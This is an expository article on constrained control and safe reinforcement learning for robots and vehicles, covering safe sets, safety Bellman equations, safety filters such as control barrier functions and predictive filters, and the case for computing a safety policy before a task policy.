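# Safety policies and task policies in constrained control

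## Safe states, safety policies and task policies

Constrained control is the problem of steering a system towards a goal while keeping it within limits it must never cross. For example, a delivery drone has to reach an address without hitting a building, and a walking robot has to cross a room without falling over. Control engineers often use two decision rules for such problems, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. A safety policy only tries to keep the system out of failure, while a task policy pursues the goal. Designers disagree about whether to build the safety policy first, build both at once, merge them into one, or leave safety until the end.

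### States, actions and return

The state of a system is a list of quantities that is enough to predict what the system will do next under a given action. For a car, it includes position, speed and heading, and also the positions of other cars, since the state covers the surroundings as well as the machine. An action is what the controller sets at each time step, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, within the hardware's limits. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, usually with a disturbance such as wind. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

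The designer describes the task by assigning a numerical reward r(s, a) to taking action a in state s. The discounted return of a run is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives twenty steps from now adds only about 1.2 to the return. States, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of reinforcement learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the MDP with a failure set, the states that the system must never enter.

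The designer specifies the failure set through a safety margin g(s), a number for each state that is negative exactly when the state is a failure. The margin is often a distance, so a car three metres from a wall has a margin of 3, and a car half a metre into the wall has a margin of −0.5. Papers differ on the sign. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a harm function that is positive in failure, so its inequalities are reversed.

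### Not having failed and being safe

A state can have a positive margin and still be unsafe. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall only 2 metres away. Its margin is positive, but it will hit the wall in about 0.07 seconds, and no braking or steering can prevent the crash. At low speeds, the states from which a collision is inevitable are nearly the same as the collision states, but as speed rises they extend far out in front of the wall.

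Bad actions in control mostly do their damage after a delay. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, describe a car whose steering angle fails to match the curve of the road for a fraction of a second. The car does not leave the track at that moment, but it may have entered a state from which it cannot avoid leaving. A controller that monitored only the margin would react too late.

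The safe set is therefore the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Every state outside it is infeasible, meaning that no policy can rule out failure from there. When failure means a crash, roboticists call such a state an inevitable collision state. The paper *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows, given the dynamics of the robot and of the obstacles, fixed or moving.

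No controller can check infinitely many future steps, so control theorists replace "for ever" with a condition on a single step. A set of states is controlled invariant if some policy, from any state in the set, picks an action whose next state is also in the set. If the set contains no failure state, a system that starts in it and keeps following that policy never fails. In a room where nothing else moves, the motionless, collision-free positions of a wheeled robot form such a set. The union of any two such sets is also controlled invariant, because the system can keep following the policy for whichever set it starts in. There is therefore a largest controlled invariant set without failure states, and this is the safe set. Its full name is the maximal controlled invariant set, and mathematicians call it the viability kernel.

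Many papers use "safe set" for any controlled invariant set that contains no failure states, however small. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods in this area, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) remark that such a set is rarely difficult to find. Finding one large enough to be useful is the hard part.

When a system is subject to disturbances, "can avoid" failure can be defined in more than one way. A robust definition requires a policy that avoids failure under every disturbance within stated bounds, while a probabilistic one requires avoidance with probability at least 1 − δ for a small δ. Under the robust definition, a state may be infeasible even though the system would probably avoid failure from it. Wider bounds mean a smaller safe set, so two engineers who agree on the machine and the failure set can still disagree about which states are safe. Any guarantee holds only under the operating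 conditions the designer assumed.

### What each policy optimises

A task policy maximizes the expected discounted return. A safety policy maximizes the lowest safety margin along the whole future path, so high margins later cannot make up for a single failure. Suppose one path has margins of 4, 3, −1 and 9, where a negative margin means failure, and another has 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first path has the larger sum, 15 against 8, but the second is better under the safety objective because its minimum is 2 rather than −1.

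The safety value of a state is the lowest margin the system will reach if it starts there and follows the safety policy. When the safety policy is optimal, the safe set is exactly the set of states whose safety value is zero or more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines its two policies similarly. The safety policy seeks the highest safety value under the worst disturbance, and the task policy seeks reward within the limits this value sets.

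A safety policy is thus an optimiser like any other. Its objective includes the margin but no term for arriving, saving energy or keeping passengers comfortable, so when designers say that they compute it without maximising reward, they mean task reward. Learning algorithms can maximise the margin through a recursion called the safety Bellman equation.

A safety policy leaves most decisions open because "never fail", as a yes-or-no requirement, ranks all safe actions equally. The margin adds a finer ranking. The relation between the two goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who founded the theory of pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. As Hsu and colleagues recount, Isaacs distinguished games of kind, which somebody wins or loses, from games of degree, which have a score. A pursuit can be treated as a game of kind, decided by whether the pursuer catches the evader, or as a game of degree,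 scored by how close the pursuer gets. An evader who plays optimally for distance also escapes whenever escape is possible, but many escape routes do not maximise distance. A policy that maximises the margin is therefore one safe policy among many, and how it ranks safe actions depends on how the designer chose to measure distance.

Even those preferences can fail to distinguish between actions. For example, if a car is parked two metres from a wall in an otherwise empty lot, every path starts with a margin of 2, so the lowest margin on any path is at most 2. Staying put, backing away slowly and driving away quickly all score the same. Hsu and colleagues' rule for the optimal safety policy picks the action that leads to the next state with the highest safety value, which breaks the tie in favour of moving away from the wall. Neither version takes into account where the car's owner wants to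 go.

Outside the safe set, every action fails the yes-or-no test, but the finer ranking is useful because some actions lead to worse failures than others. Zhang and colleagues gave a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom a harm function that measures how far the robot intrudes on a region around a person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance and stayed clear of the region. After a strong push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person. Falling did not count as a failure because the designers had left it out of the harm function. Someone who owned the robot and lived alone might have included falling in the failure set.

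A task policy is not guaranteed to respect safety limits. If the reward includes no penalty for hitting a wall, maximizing the return favors slowing down before the wall only when a crash would lose other reward. Even with a penalty, the return is a sum, so enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

### Why avoiding failure never requires progress

A wheeled robot in an empty room can fully satisfy its safety policy by standing still. Hsu and colleagues note that some customers would return such a robot. They also mention prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe opening in moderately busy highway traffic. Computer scientists have shown that this gap between staying safe and completing a task is general, not limited to particular designs.

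*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of property that must be proved to show that a program with several simultaneous processes is correct. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In Lamport's leading example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. Lamport's proof of this property allows runs in which only one process ever gets a turn, and he notes that a proof of liveness would have to exclude such runs. Even two processes that did nothing would satisfy the safety property, although no message would ever arrive.

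In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the distinction precisely. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can repair the violation. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. "Never enter the failure set" is a safety property because once a path has entered the set, say at step 40, nothing that follows can undo the violation. "Eventually reach the loading dock" is a liveness property because the path can still reach the dock after any finite beginning.

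Alpern and Schneider then proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every sequence except those in P̄ but not in P. The intersection of P̄ and L is then P. L must also be a liveness property, because if some finite beginning had no continuation in L, one could remove all its continuations from P̄ and obtain a smaller safety property that still contained P. The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the trivial one that every sequence satisfies. A designer therefore cannot use a failure set to require that something eventually happen.

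Deadlines are a partial exception. "Reach the dock within ten minutes" is a safety property because any violation can be identified at a specific time. If the designer includes time in the state and counts lateness as failure, the safety policy will move toward the dock, but only because the failure set now includes part of the task.

Two differences between programs and machines matter when the idea of a safety property is applied to control. The first is that a program can always stop. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, observes that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, and that a safety property allows a run to halt at any point. A drone in flight cannot halt in that sense, and a humanoid in mid-stride may fall if it tries. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) addresses the problem of identifying the states from which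 a humanoid can carry out its emergency stop without falling or hitting something. Standing still satisfies a safety policy only where the dynamics permit it. The second difference is that a machine's dynamics limit which states can follow. Alpern and Schneider allow any sequence of states as a continuation, including physically impossible ones, so by their definition the doomed car two metres from the wall has violated nothing until it hits. The safe set takes the dynamics into account, so its boundary lies well before the wall.

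Control theorists have adopted the terms "safety" and "liveness". In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) give invariance, the property of never leaving a set, as an example of safety, and asymptotic stability, eventually settling at a target point, as an example of liveness. They argue that their field has given far more attention to liveness than to safety.

Solving the two parts of a requirement separately and intersecting the results can give the wrong answer. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) shows that from some states a robot can reach its target or avoid failure, but not both, because the actions that achieve one rule out the other. This objection has less force against a task policy that optimises over the actions that keep the system in the safe set, because it optimises with the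 safety restrictions already in place.

### The safety filter

The usual way to restrict a task policy to those actions is to add a safety filter, a layer between the policy and the machine that checks each proposed action and changes or replaces it if it would take the system out of the safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that filters with very different origins share three parts. The fallback policy is a safety policy held in reserve. The monitor uses the current state and the proposed action to check whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after that action. The intervention rule determines what the filter does if the fallback could not.

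In their example, a robot moves through an unmapped building, and its fallback is to brake. The monitor checks whether the robot, after taking the proposed step, could still come to a full stop within a set number of steps and inside the space its sensors have confirmed to be free. If not, the robot brakes instead. The robot stays safe at every step because it starts at rest in free space, where braking works, and every action the monitor allows leaves it somewhere braking will still work. This holds for any task policy, even one that is badly trained or malicious. The fallback must remain available, even if the robot never uses it.

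Recent papers keep this division but vary the parts. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most existing filters intervene in an all-or-nothing way. Hsu and colleagues warn that such switching can make a machine judder at the edge of the safe set, as the task policy repeatedly moves it outwards and the fallback moves it back. One alternative is to make the smallest change to the action that restores safety. Another is the filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), which measures how much room would be left if the system started braking now. If that falls below a threshold, the filter blends the proposed command with a braking command.

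A filter can be no more permissive than its fallback. If the fallback can only brake, the monitor will reject an approach to an obstacle that a good driver could steer around, so the task policy loses safe actions. A perfect filter blocks every action that would leave the safe set and changes no others. Oh and colleagues formalize this by requiring that, in every state of the safe set, the filter outputs a safe action and leaves the task policy's proposal unchanged if it is already safe. The definition does not specify which safe action should replace a blocked one. Hsu and colleagues caution that a perfect filter is impractical to compute for most robots of interest, so working filters approximate it.

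Oh and colleagues also treat the filter as part of the environment in which the task policy learns. When the policy proposes an action in this filtered environment, the outcome and reward are those of whatever action the filter lets through. For a task policy that has no information about the filter, this is equivalent to an environment in which no action leads to failure.

Designers have four main ways of arranging these pieces. In the safety-first design, which Oh and colleagues adopt, the designer obtains the safety policy and its filter first, then trains the task policy in the filtered environment. In the single-policy design, one policy maximises reward while a constraint or penalty discourages unsafe behaviour, often in the form of a constrained MDP, which limits expected safety cost. In the joint design, which Li and colleagues use, the designer trains the task policy and the safety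 policy together. In the safety-last design, which Wabersich and colleagues describe, the designer adds a filter to an existing controller, whether hand-built, learned or human.

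## How a safety policy is computed without a task reward

Designers can compute a safety policy in much the same way as a task policy. For both, they define each state's value in terms of the next state's value. The two calculations differ in how they combine what happens in the current state with the next state's value.

### Two recursions

The return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state onwards. If T(s) is the highest return available from state s, and s′ is the state that follows action a, then

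T(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ T(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who worked alongside Isaacs at RAND.

The lowest margin along a path splits in a similar way. It is either the margin now or the lowest margin on the rest of the path, whichever is smaller. No action can change the margin now, so the policy can only try to make the rest of the path as good as possible. Suppose it picks action a and the disturbance w then does its worst. The system arrives at a new state s′ = f(s, a, w), from which the best it can still achieve is V(s′). The safety value V therefore satisfies

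V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }.

This is the safety Bellman equation. Control theorists call the version with a disturbance the Isaacs equation. The order of the maximum and the minimum matters because the disturbance comes second, which allows a gust of wind, for example, to respond to the steering. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, set the two recursions side by side and have the disturbance move second in both.

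On a path with margins 5, 2, −1, 8 and 8, the safety value of each state is the lowest margin from that state onward, which is −1 for the first three states and 8 for the last two. The safety recursion works backwards from the end of the path and sets each state's value to the smaller of its own margin and the next state's value, so the −1 passes unchanged to every earlier state. If a designer treated the same margins as rewards, with γ = 0.9, the return would be 12.7 at the failure state and 17.1 at the start, because the two 8s outweigh the −1.

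Taking the worst case over disturbances also prevents a good outcome from offsetting a bad one. Suppose the next state has a value of 9 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The average is 8, so averaging would classify the present state as safe despite a one in ten chance of failure. Rao and colleagues take the worst case over a bounded disturbance but average over any randomness that remains. A positive value in their equation therefore rules out failure only if the disturbance accounts for all the uncertainty.

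### Why the safety equation needs a discount

Computers usually solve such equations by repetition. They start with a guess at the value of every state, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess.

The task equation can be solved by repeated calculation from any first guess. If two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state, both calculations use the same rewards and multiply the guessed future values by γ = 0.9, so the results differ by at most 9 after one round and by less than 0.1 after 44. An operation that shrinks every such gap by a fixed factor is called a contraction. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated rounds converge to it.

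The plain safety equation has no γ. Taking maxima and minima never widens the gap between two guesses, but it may not narrow it either, so the equation can have more than one solution. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example, in which every state is guessed to have the same value, lower than every margin in the problem. If the worst margin is −1 and the guess is −5, the right-hand side is −5 everywhere, so the guess solves the equation. A guess of −6 also solves it, and both solutions label every state as doomed.

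False solutions can only underestimate the true safety value. Given any solution V, a policy can choose actions that keep V from falling, so the margins along its path never drop below the starting value of V. Repeatedly applying the equation finds the true value if the first guess is the margin g, because after k rounds the guess equals the highest minimum margin that any choice of actions can maintain over k steps. A program that stores one number per state can easily start from g. A neural network that learns from samples keeps adding errors, and without a contraction these errors are not guaranteed to shrink.

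Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount. Leaving out the disturbance, their equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

1 − γ can be read as the probability that the run ends at this step, so that only the current margin counts. The current guess of the safety value appears only in the term multiplied by γ, so the equation is a contraction, and its solution approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues checked learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and safety policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

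Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. The term (1 − γ) g(s) gives weight to the current margin, so the discounted value is never below the true one and can be positive even when failure is unavoidable. For example, a sledge without brakes slides towards a wall with margins of 4, 3, 2 and 1, then crashes with a margin of −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values are −1 at the crash and, going backwards, −0.8, −0.52, −0.17 and +0.25, so the sledge is classified as safe four steps before a certain crash. With γ = 0.99, and margins that keep rising by 1 per step further back, this error first appears fourteen steps before the crash.

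Engineers therefore raise γ towards 1 during training, but this weakens the contraction. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object that γ controls both the stability of training and the accuracy of the result. Their method looks a random number of steps ahead along a recorded run, averaging 1/(1 − λ) steps, or 100 for λ = 0.99. It takes the worst margin over those steps and uses the learned value at the end only some of the time. The frequency with which it uses that value controls stability, while λ controls accuracy. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, in simulation and on hardware, this method located the boundary between safe and doomed states better than the one-step method. But they evaluated an existing walking policy, so a bad value means that this policy will fail, while another might still save the robot.

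Another option is to discount the margin itself, as El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) do in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. They prove that the resulting equation is a contraction. For the problem of avoiding failure, it becomes V(s) = min{ g(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }. Multiplying by γ doesn't change the sign, so a doomed state keeps a negative value however distant the failure. With γ = 0.9, the sledge has a value of −0.66 four steps before the crash.

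The drawback is that the value doesn't show which safe states have larger margins. Over an unlimited horizon, repeated discounting shrinks every positive margin towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero. Akametalu and colleagues had considered this form and rejected it for a related reason. Discounting a positive future margin makes it look worse, when it should only make it count less. When γ = 0.9, a failure a hundred steps away also has a value of only about −0.00003, which a neural network could hardly distinguish from zero.

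### From one value to a menu of actions

A state s is safe if V(s) is zero or more. Designers can use V to find the allowed actions and the safety policy by looking one step ahead. An action a is allowed in s if V(f(s, a, w)) is zero or more for every disturbance w. The safety policy picks the action with the highest worst-case value of V(f(s, a, w)). A perfect filter lets the task policy take any allowed action. Every safe state has at least one allowed action, because otherwise V(s) would be negative.

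Li and colleagues assign a safety value to each combination of state, action and disturbance, which lets an algorithm learn the set of safe actions in each state from experience, without a model of the dynamics. Their method, dual policy iteration, improves the safety policy and the task policy together and restricts the task policy to these safe actions.

In an example small enough to work by hand, a car on a row of cells has d free cells ahead of it and a speed k from 0 to 3. Each state is a pair (d, k). At each step the car changes its speed by at most 1, then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. It crashes if d falls below 0.

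The first pass removes the states in which every action causes an immediate crash, which are (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3). At (0, 2), the car's lowest available speed is 1, and it has no free cell to move into. At (0, 3) and (1, 3), the lowest available speed is 2, which also carries the car too far.

The second pass treats those three states as crashes. At (2, 3), the car can keep its speed and crash, or brake to speed 2 and arrive at (0, 2), which the first pass removed, so the second pass removes (2, 3). A third pass removes nothing. For example, (3, 3) stays because the car can brake to (1, 2), then to (0, 1), and then stop. The remaining states form the safe set, and the table lists the speeds the car may choose next in each of them.

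| Free cells ahead | At speed 0 | At speed 1 | At speed 2 | At speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | doomed | doomed |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | doomed |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | doomed |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

The calculation does not use a destination, so the same table applies to a driver in a hurry and to one who wants to park. Standing still is an option whenever the car is at speed 0 or 1.

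The table also excludes some moves that don't cause an immediate crash. With five free cells ahead and a speed of 2, the car could accelerate to 3 and reach (2, 3), with two free cells left. From there, it would crash two steps later even with full braking.

The safety Bellman equation gives the same safe set. If the margin is d and the calculation allows the car to keep moving after a crash, the safety value is V = d − k(k − 1)/2, where the subtracted term is the distance the car covers under full braking. The value is −1 at (d, k) = (2, 3) and 4 at (5, 2).

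Suppose the road is icy, so the car may slide one extra cell whenever it moves. To avoid a crash in the worst case, it now needs two free cells at speed 2 instead of one, and five at speed 3 instead of three. The number of doomed states in which the car has not yet crashed rises from four to seven.

For a real machine, the table becomes a grid over continuous state variables. Control theorists call this method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the differential equation that replaces the recursion in continuous time. Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points for a pendulum, and the computation took about a minute on a laptop. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the limit at about six. With 100 points per variable, six variables require a trillion grid points. Learning the values avoids the grid but introduces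 errors that a grid computation would not have.

### Control barrier functions

Other methods avoid computing the whole safety value and settle for a smaller safe set. One of them uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside a chosen safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. It limits how fast the system may approach the edge. In its simplest form, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −c h,

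where c is a positive constant. With c = 0.2 per second, h may fall by at most 2 per second when it is 10, and by at most 0.2 per second when it is 1. On the edge, it may not fall at all. By Nagumo's theorem of 1942, the condition on the edge is enough to keep a smoothly moving system inside the set. The rest of the inequality makes the system slow down gradually as it gets near.

At every control step, the filter looks for the action that satisfies the inequality and the hardware's limits and is closest, in squared distance, to the task policy's proposal. In many machines, the action enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes the inequality linear in the action too. The search is then a quadratic programme, which computers can solve quickly. Wabersich and colleagues give the example of a racing drone that a human pilot flies at 100 km/h while a barrier-based filter runs on its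 on-board computer.

Suppose a controller directly sets the speed of a cart moving toward a wall, where h is the distance to the wall in metres and c is 1 per second. The inequality then limits the speed in metres per second to at most the distance in metres. At 2 metres from the wall, the filter reduces a proposed 3 m/s to 2 m/s. Because this cart can stop instantly, 3 m/s was still safe, and a perfect filter would have allowed it.

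The same thing happens to the car on the row of cells if its safety value serves as the barrier and each step may reduce that value by at most half. The car then needs 11 free cells instead of 6 to accelerate from speed 2 to speed 3. In return, it brakes gradually, whereas a switching filter would override it suddenly at the edge.

The method needs a valid barrier function, which is hard to find. Distance from failure does not work for the pendulum or the car, because near the edge the inequality may require more torque or braking than the machine can produce. Engineers have derived barrier functions by hand, by numerical optimisation and from data, but Wabersich and colleagues say that how to find them in general is an open question, especially for systems with limited inputs. Hsu and colleagues note that the safety value is a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth enough. A designer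 who has already computed the safety value can therefore use it as a barrier function, which gives gradual braking over the whole safe set.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter computes an escape plan while the machine is running. At each step it searches for a sequence of N actions that keeps the system within all limits and ends in a terminal set, a small region that the designer knows to be safe. The first action must be as close as possible to the proposed one. The machine carries out only that first action, and then the filter plans again. If the filter cannot find a better plan, it can safely follow the rest of the old one and then take an action that keeps the system in the terminal set.

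The filter requires a good model, a terminal set and enough computing power to solve the planning problem in time. The terminal set can be as simple as a single resting position. A disturbance may push the system into a state from which no plan exists, so designers often allow the filter to break a limit at a high penalty. The filter can then still return an action, but it no longer guarantees that the system stays within its limits.

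A longer plan can give the task policy more freedom. Suppose that after each move the car on the row of cells must be able to stop within N further steps. With N = 1, the filter limits the car to speed 1, even on an empty road. With N = 2, the limit is speed 2, and with N = 3 the filter allows every option in the table.

Wabersich and colleagues compared the methods on an upright pendulum that had to stay within 0.3 radians of vertical. Its motor could supply at most 3 newton-metres of torque, too little to overcome gravity beyond about 0.15 radians. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians was therefore within the limit but certain to fall past it. For six seconds, the proposed torque alternated between full power in one direction and the other.

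All the filters kept the pendulum safe. The filter with a grid-based safety value intervened less than a simple switching filter built around a linear controller, whose safe set was much smaller. The barrier-based filter removed the rapid switching of the torque but had a smaller safe set than the grid-based one. A predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead changed the proposed torque least, though it needed orders of magnitude more computation during operation. When it planned 2 steps ahead, it changed the torque most.

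They also computed an ideal filter with access to all of the task policy's future proposals. It overrode the task policy for about the first two seconds and then made no further changes, so its total change was far smaller than that of any practical filter. A perfect filter does not achieve this small a total, because it never changes a safe action to avoid a larger change later.

### Backup manoeuvres checked by simulation

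A designer may already know a manoeuvre that makes the machine safe, such as pulling into an empty lane. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters built around such a manoeuvre. All three need a backup policy, a terminal set in which the policy can keep the machine indefinitely, and a model for simulating the machine under that policy.

Model predictive shielding works like the braking robot's filter. It simulates one control step of the task policy followed by the backup policy, and lets the task policy act only if the simulated path stays safe and reaches the terminal set in time. The backup control barrier function uses the lowest margin along the simulated backup path as its barrier and adjusts the action with a quadratic programme. Gatekeeper also simulates the task policy followed by the backup policy, but it tries many switching times and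 keeps the latest one that works.

The difference matters when a manoeuvre is impossible now but will be possible soon. A robot in a corridor may be unable to retreat to a side pocket before an oncoming obstacle arrives, but able to reach the exit if it keeps going. A filter that checks only whether the robot can retreat immediately will stop the robot.

Kim and colleagues compare the sets of states in which each filter leaves the task policy's action unchanged. Gatekeeper's set contains the whole set for model predictive shielding, because one step is among the switching times gatekeeper checks. It also contains the interior of the set for the backup barrier function. From a state in that interior, the barrier filter leaves the task policy's actions unchanged for at least a short time while the backup remains available, so gatekeeper can find a valid switching time. The proof does not cover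 states on the boundary, where the barrier filter might have to intervene immediately afterwards.

They then ran two simulated tasks, each from five random starting positions. In one, a robot had to get through a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor passed repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. In the other, a car had a clear lane ahead but a moving obstacle in the next lane.

| Filter | Corridor: steps left unchanged | Corridor: goal reached | Highway: steps left unchanged |
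|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

In the corridor, the first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot waited there once, until the obstacle passed, and then reached the goal. When the computer tested the switching times in parallel, gatekeeper took about 1.3 milliseconds per decision, the same as model predictive shielding.

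These scenarios suit gatekeeper because the backup manoeuvre is awkward and the task policy is safe for long stretches. Kim and colleagues note that with a short search horizon or few switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding, and that a poor backup policy or an inaccurate model weakens all three filters. Gatekeeper also has to predict what the task policy will do for up to ten seconds in the corridor, which is feasible for a fixed controller but much harder for a human driver or a policy that is still learning. The menu computed from the safety value needs no such prediction and holds for any task policy.

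With a perfect model, all these filters keep the system in the safe set, but they differ in how many safe actions they block. Hsu and colleagues show that model predictive shielding becomes a perfect filter if its backup is the optimal safety policy and its terminal set is the whole safe set. But to get those, the designer would have to solve the safety Bellman equation after all.

### Is safety only another reward?

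A safety policy can be described as a task policy with an unusual reward. The reward is −1 when the system enters the failure set, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. With discount factor γ, the return is 0 if the system never fails and −γⁿ if it fails after n safe steps. The policies with the highest possible return, 0, are exactly those that never fail.

This is correct, and the reward has some advantages. Its Bellman equation is the ordinary one, a contraction with a single solution, and for any γ between 0 and 1 the value is zero on the safe set and negative outside it. In the car example with γ = 0.9, the three states from the first pass have a value of −1, (2, 3) has −0.9, and all the others have 0. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) establishes a similar link in continuous time. It proves that a value built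 from a running cost, which adds up over time as rewards do, identifies exactly the states from which a system can reach a given set.

A sum works here because the rewards are only −1 and 0, so no positive reward can offset a failure. The margin is still useful for learning. Hsu and colleagues report that algorithms trained on a yes-or-no failure signal tend to learn slowly and can learn only from actual failures, whereas a margin also lets them learn from near misses.

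The two policies therefore differ in their objectives. Suppose the designer keeps the −1 for a crash but adds 5 points for passing a gate that the car can pass only by entering the state (2, 3). The policy with the highest return now collects the points and crashes two steps later.

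## The case for computing the safety policy first

A task policy that must never cause a failure has to pick, in every state, an action after which failure is still avoidable. Whether an action qualifies depends on the next state and the states after it, for as long as the machine runs. Designers who compute the safety policy first therefore argue that they must work out the safe set before they can say which actions the task policy may choose from.

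### Why the task depends on the safe set

In state (3, 2), the car on the row of cells has three free cells ahead and a speed of 2. It may brake to speed 1 or hold its speed, but it may not accelerate. Accelerating to speed 3 would not cause an immediate crash, but it would use up the three free cells and bring the car to (0, 3), where every available speed leads to a crash. A designer who did not know that a crash is unavoidable from (0, 3) would have no reason to forbid the acceleration.

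Suppose the reward at each step is the number of cells the car covers, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a crash ends the run with no further reward. Accelerating earns 3 and then nothing. Holding speed earns 2, but the car must then slow to speed 1, which adds 0.9 for a return of 2.9. Braking at once earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A task policy that maximised the return over all three actions would accelerate and crash. Once the designer removes acceleration from the available actions, the best return is 2.9, from holding speed, and the task policy needs no other safety rule.

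The task calculation needs the list of allowed speeds, but that list came from only the dynamics and the failure set, before anyone chose a reward. Hsu and colleagues therefore state as a proposition that, with a perfect filter in place, finding the best policy that stays safe for ever becomes an ordinary optimisation problem with no safety condition. They compare this to a separation principle, because one team can design the filter without knowing the task while another designs the task policy without considering safety.

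Oh and colleagues prove that a menu of actions for each state can replace the endless constraint, because the policies that always choose from the menu are exactly those that satisfy the constraint from every safe state. A policy that starts in the safe set and always picks from the menu stays in that set, so it never fails. If a policy sometimes picks an action off the menu in a safe state, the next state is infeasible with positive probability, so the policy cannot guarantee safety.

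A check that only looks a fixed number of steps ahead for a crash takes less computation, but it does not give the same set of allowed actions. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with three states. An untrusted controller moves the machine from a safe state to one that is not a failure but from which every action leads to failure. A filter that looks one step ahead allows the move. A filter that looks further ahead would block it, but would still allow a move that leads to an unavoidable crash beyond its lookahead. Miller and colleagues also tested two lookahead filters on simulated vehicles that had to follow a leader closely, and commonly found scenarios in which the filters let the follower violate its safety limits.

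A fixed list of allowed actions for each position is possible only because the constraint tolerates no failures. Suppose a designer instead allows a delivery robot a 1% chance of failure per trip, and its route has two shortcuts that each carry a 1% risk. The robot may take either shortcut but not both, so whether it may take the second depends on whether it took the first, which a fixed list cannot express. Which shortcut is worth the risk also depends on how much time each one saves, so the reward now helps determine which actions are allowed. The case for computing safety separately is therefore strongest where a single failure is unacceptable.

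Even then, the dependence does not require computing the safety policy first. Li and colleagues' dual policy iteration improves the safety policy and the task policy together. Miller and colleagues prove that, in a system with finitely many states, a single policy can also achieve the best safe behaviour if the designer subtracts a large enough penalty for failure. Neither method starts from a finished safe set. Designers who want to finish the safety policy first therefore also rely on practical arguments.

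### Reuse, checking and protection during learning

One safety policy can serve many tasks. Oh and colleagues point out that a designer needs to compute the filter only once for any number of task policies, provided that the transition probabilities and the failure set stay the same. In a single-policy design, the designer has to solve for safety again, along with the task, for each new reward.

Reusing a safety policy across tasks can save considerable training, because safety may take longer to learn than the task. In simulations using Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of robot tasks, Oh and colleagues trained their safety policy for 2 million steps and compared task policies after 100,000 or 150,000 steps. However, their two tasks could not share a filter because they had different failure sets. The robot had to avoid four pillars and a wall in one task, and only a wall in the other.

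Everyday changes can break the condition too. A heavier parcel alters a drone's dynamics, and a new armchair alters a household robot's failure set. A designer can prepare for the parcel by computing the safe set for the worst load in a stated range, which makes the set smaller than necessary for lighter loads. For the armchair, the designer can include obstacle positions in the state, which makes the computation larger. The designer needs neither precaution when only the destination or deadline changes.

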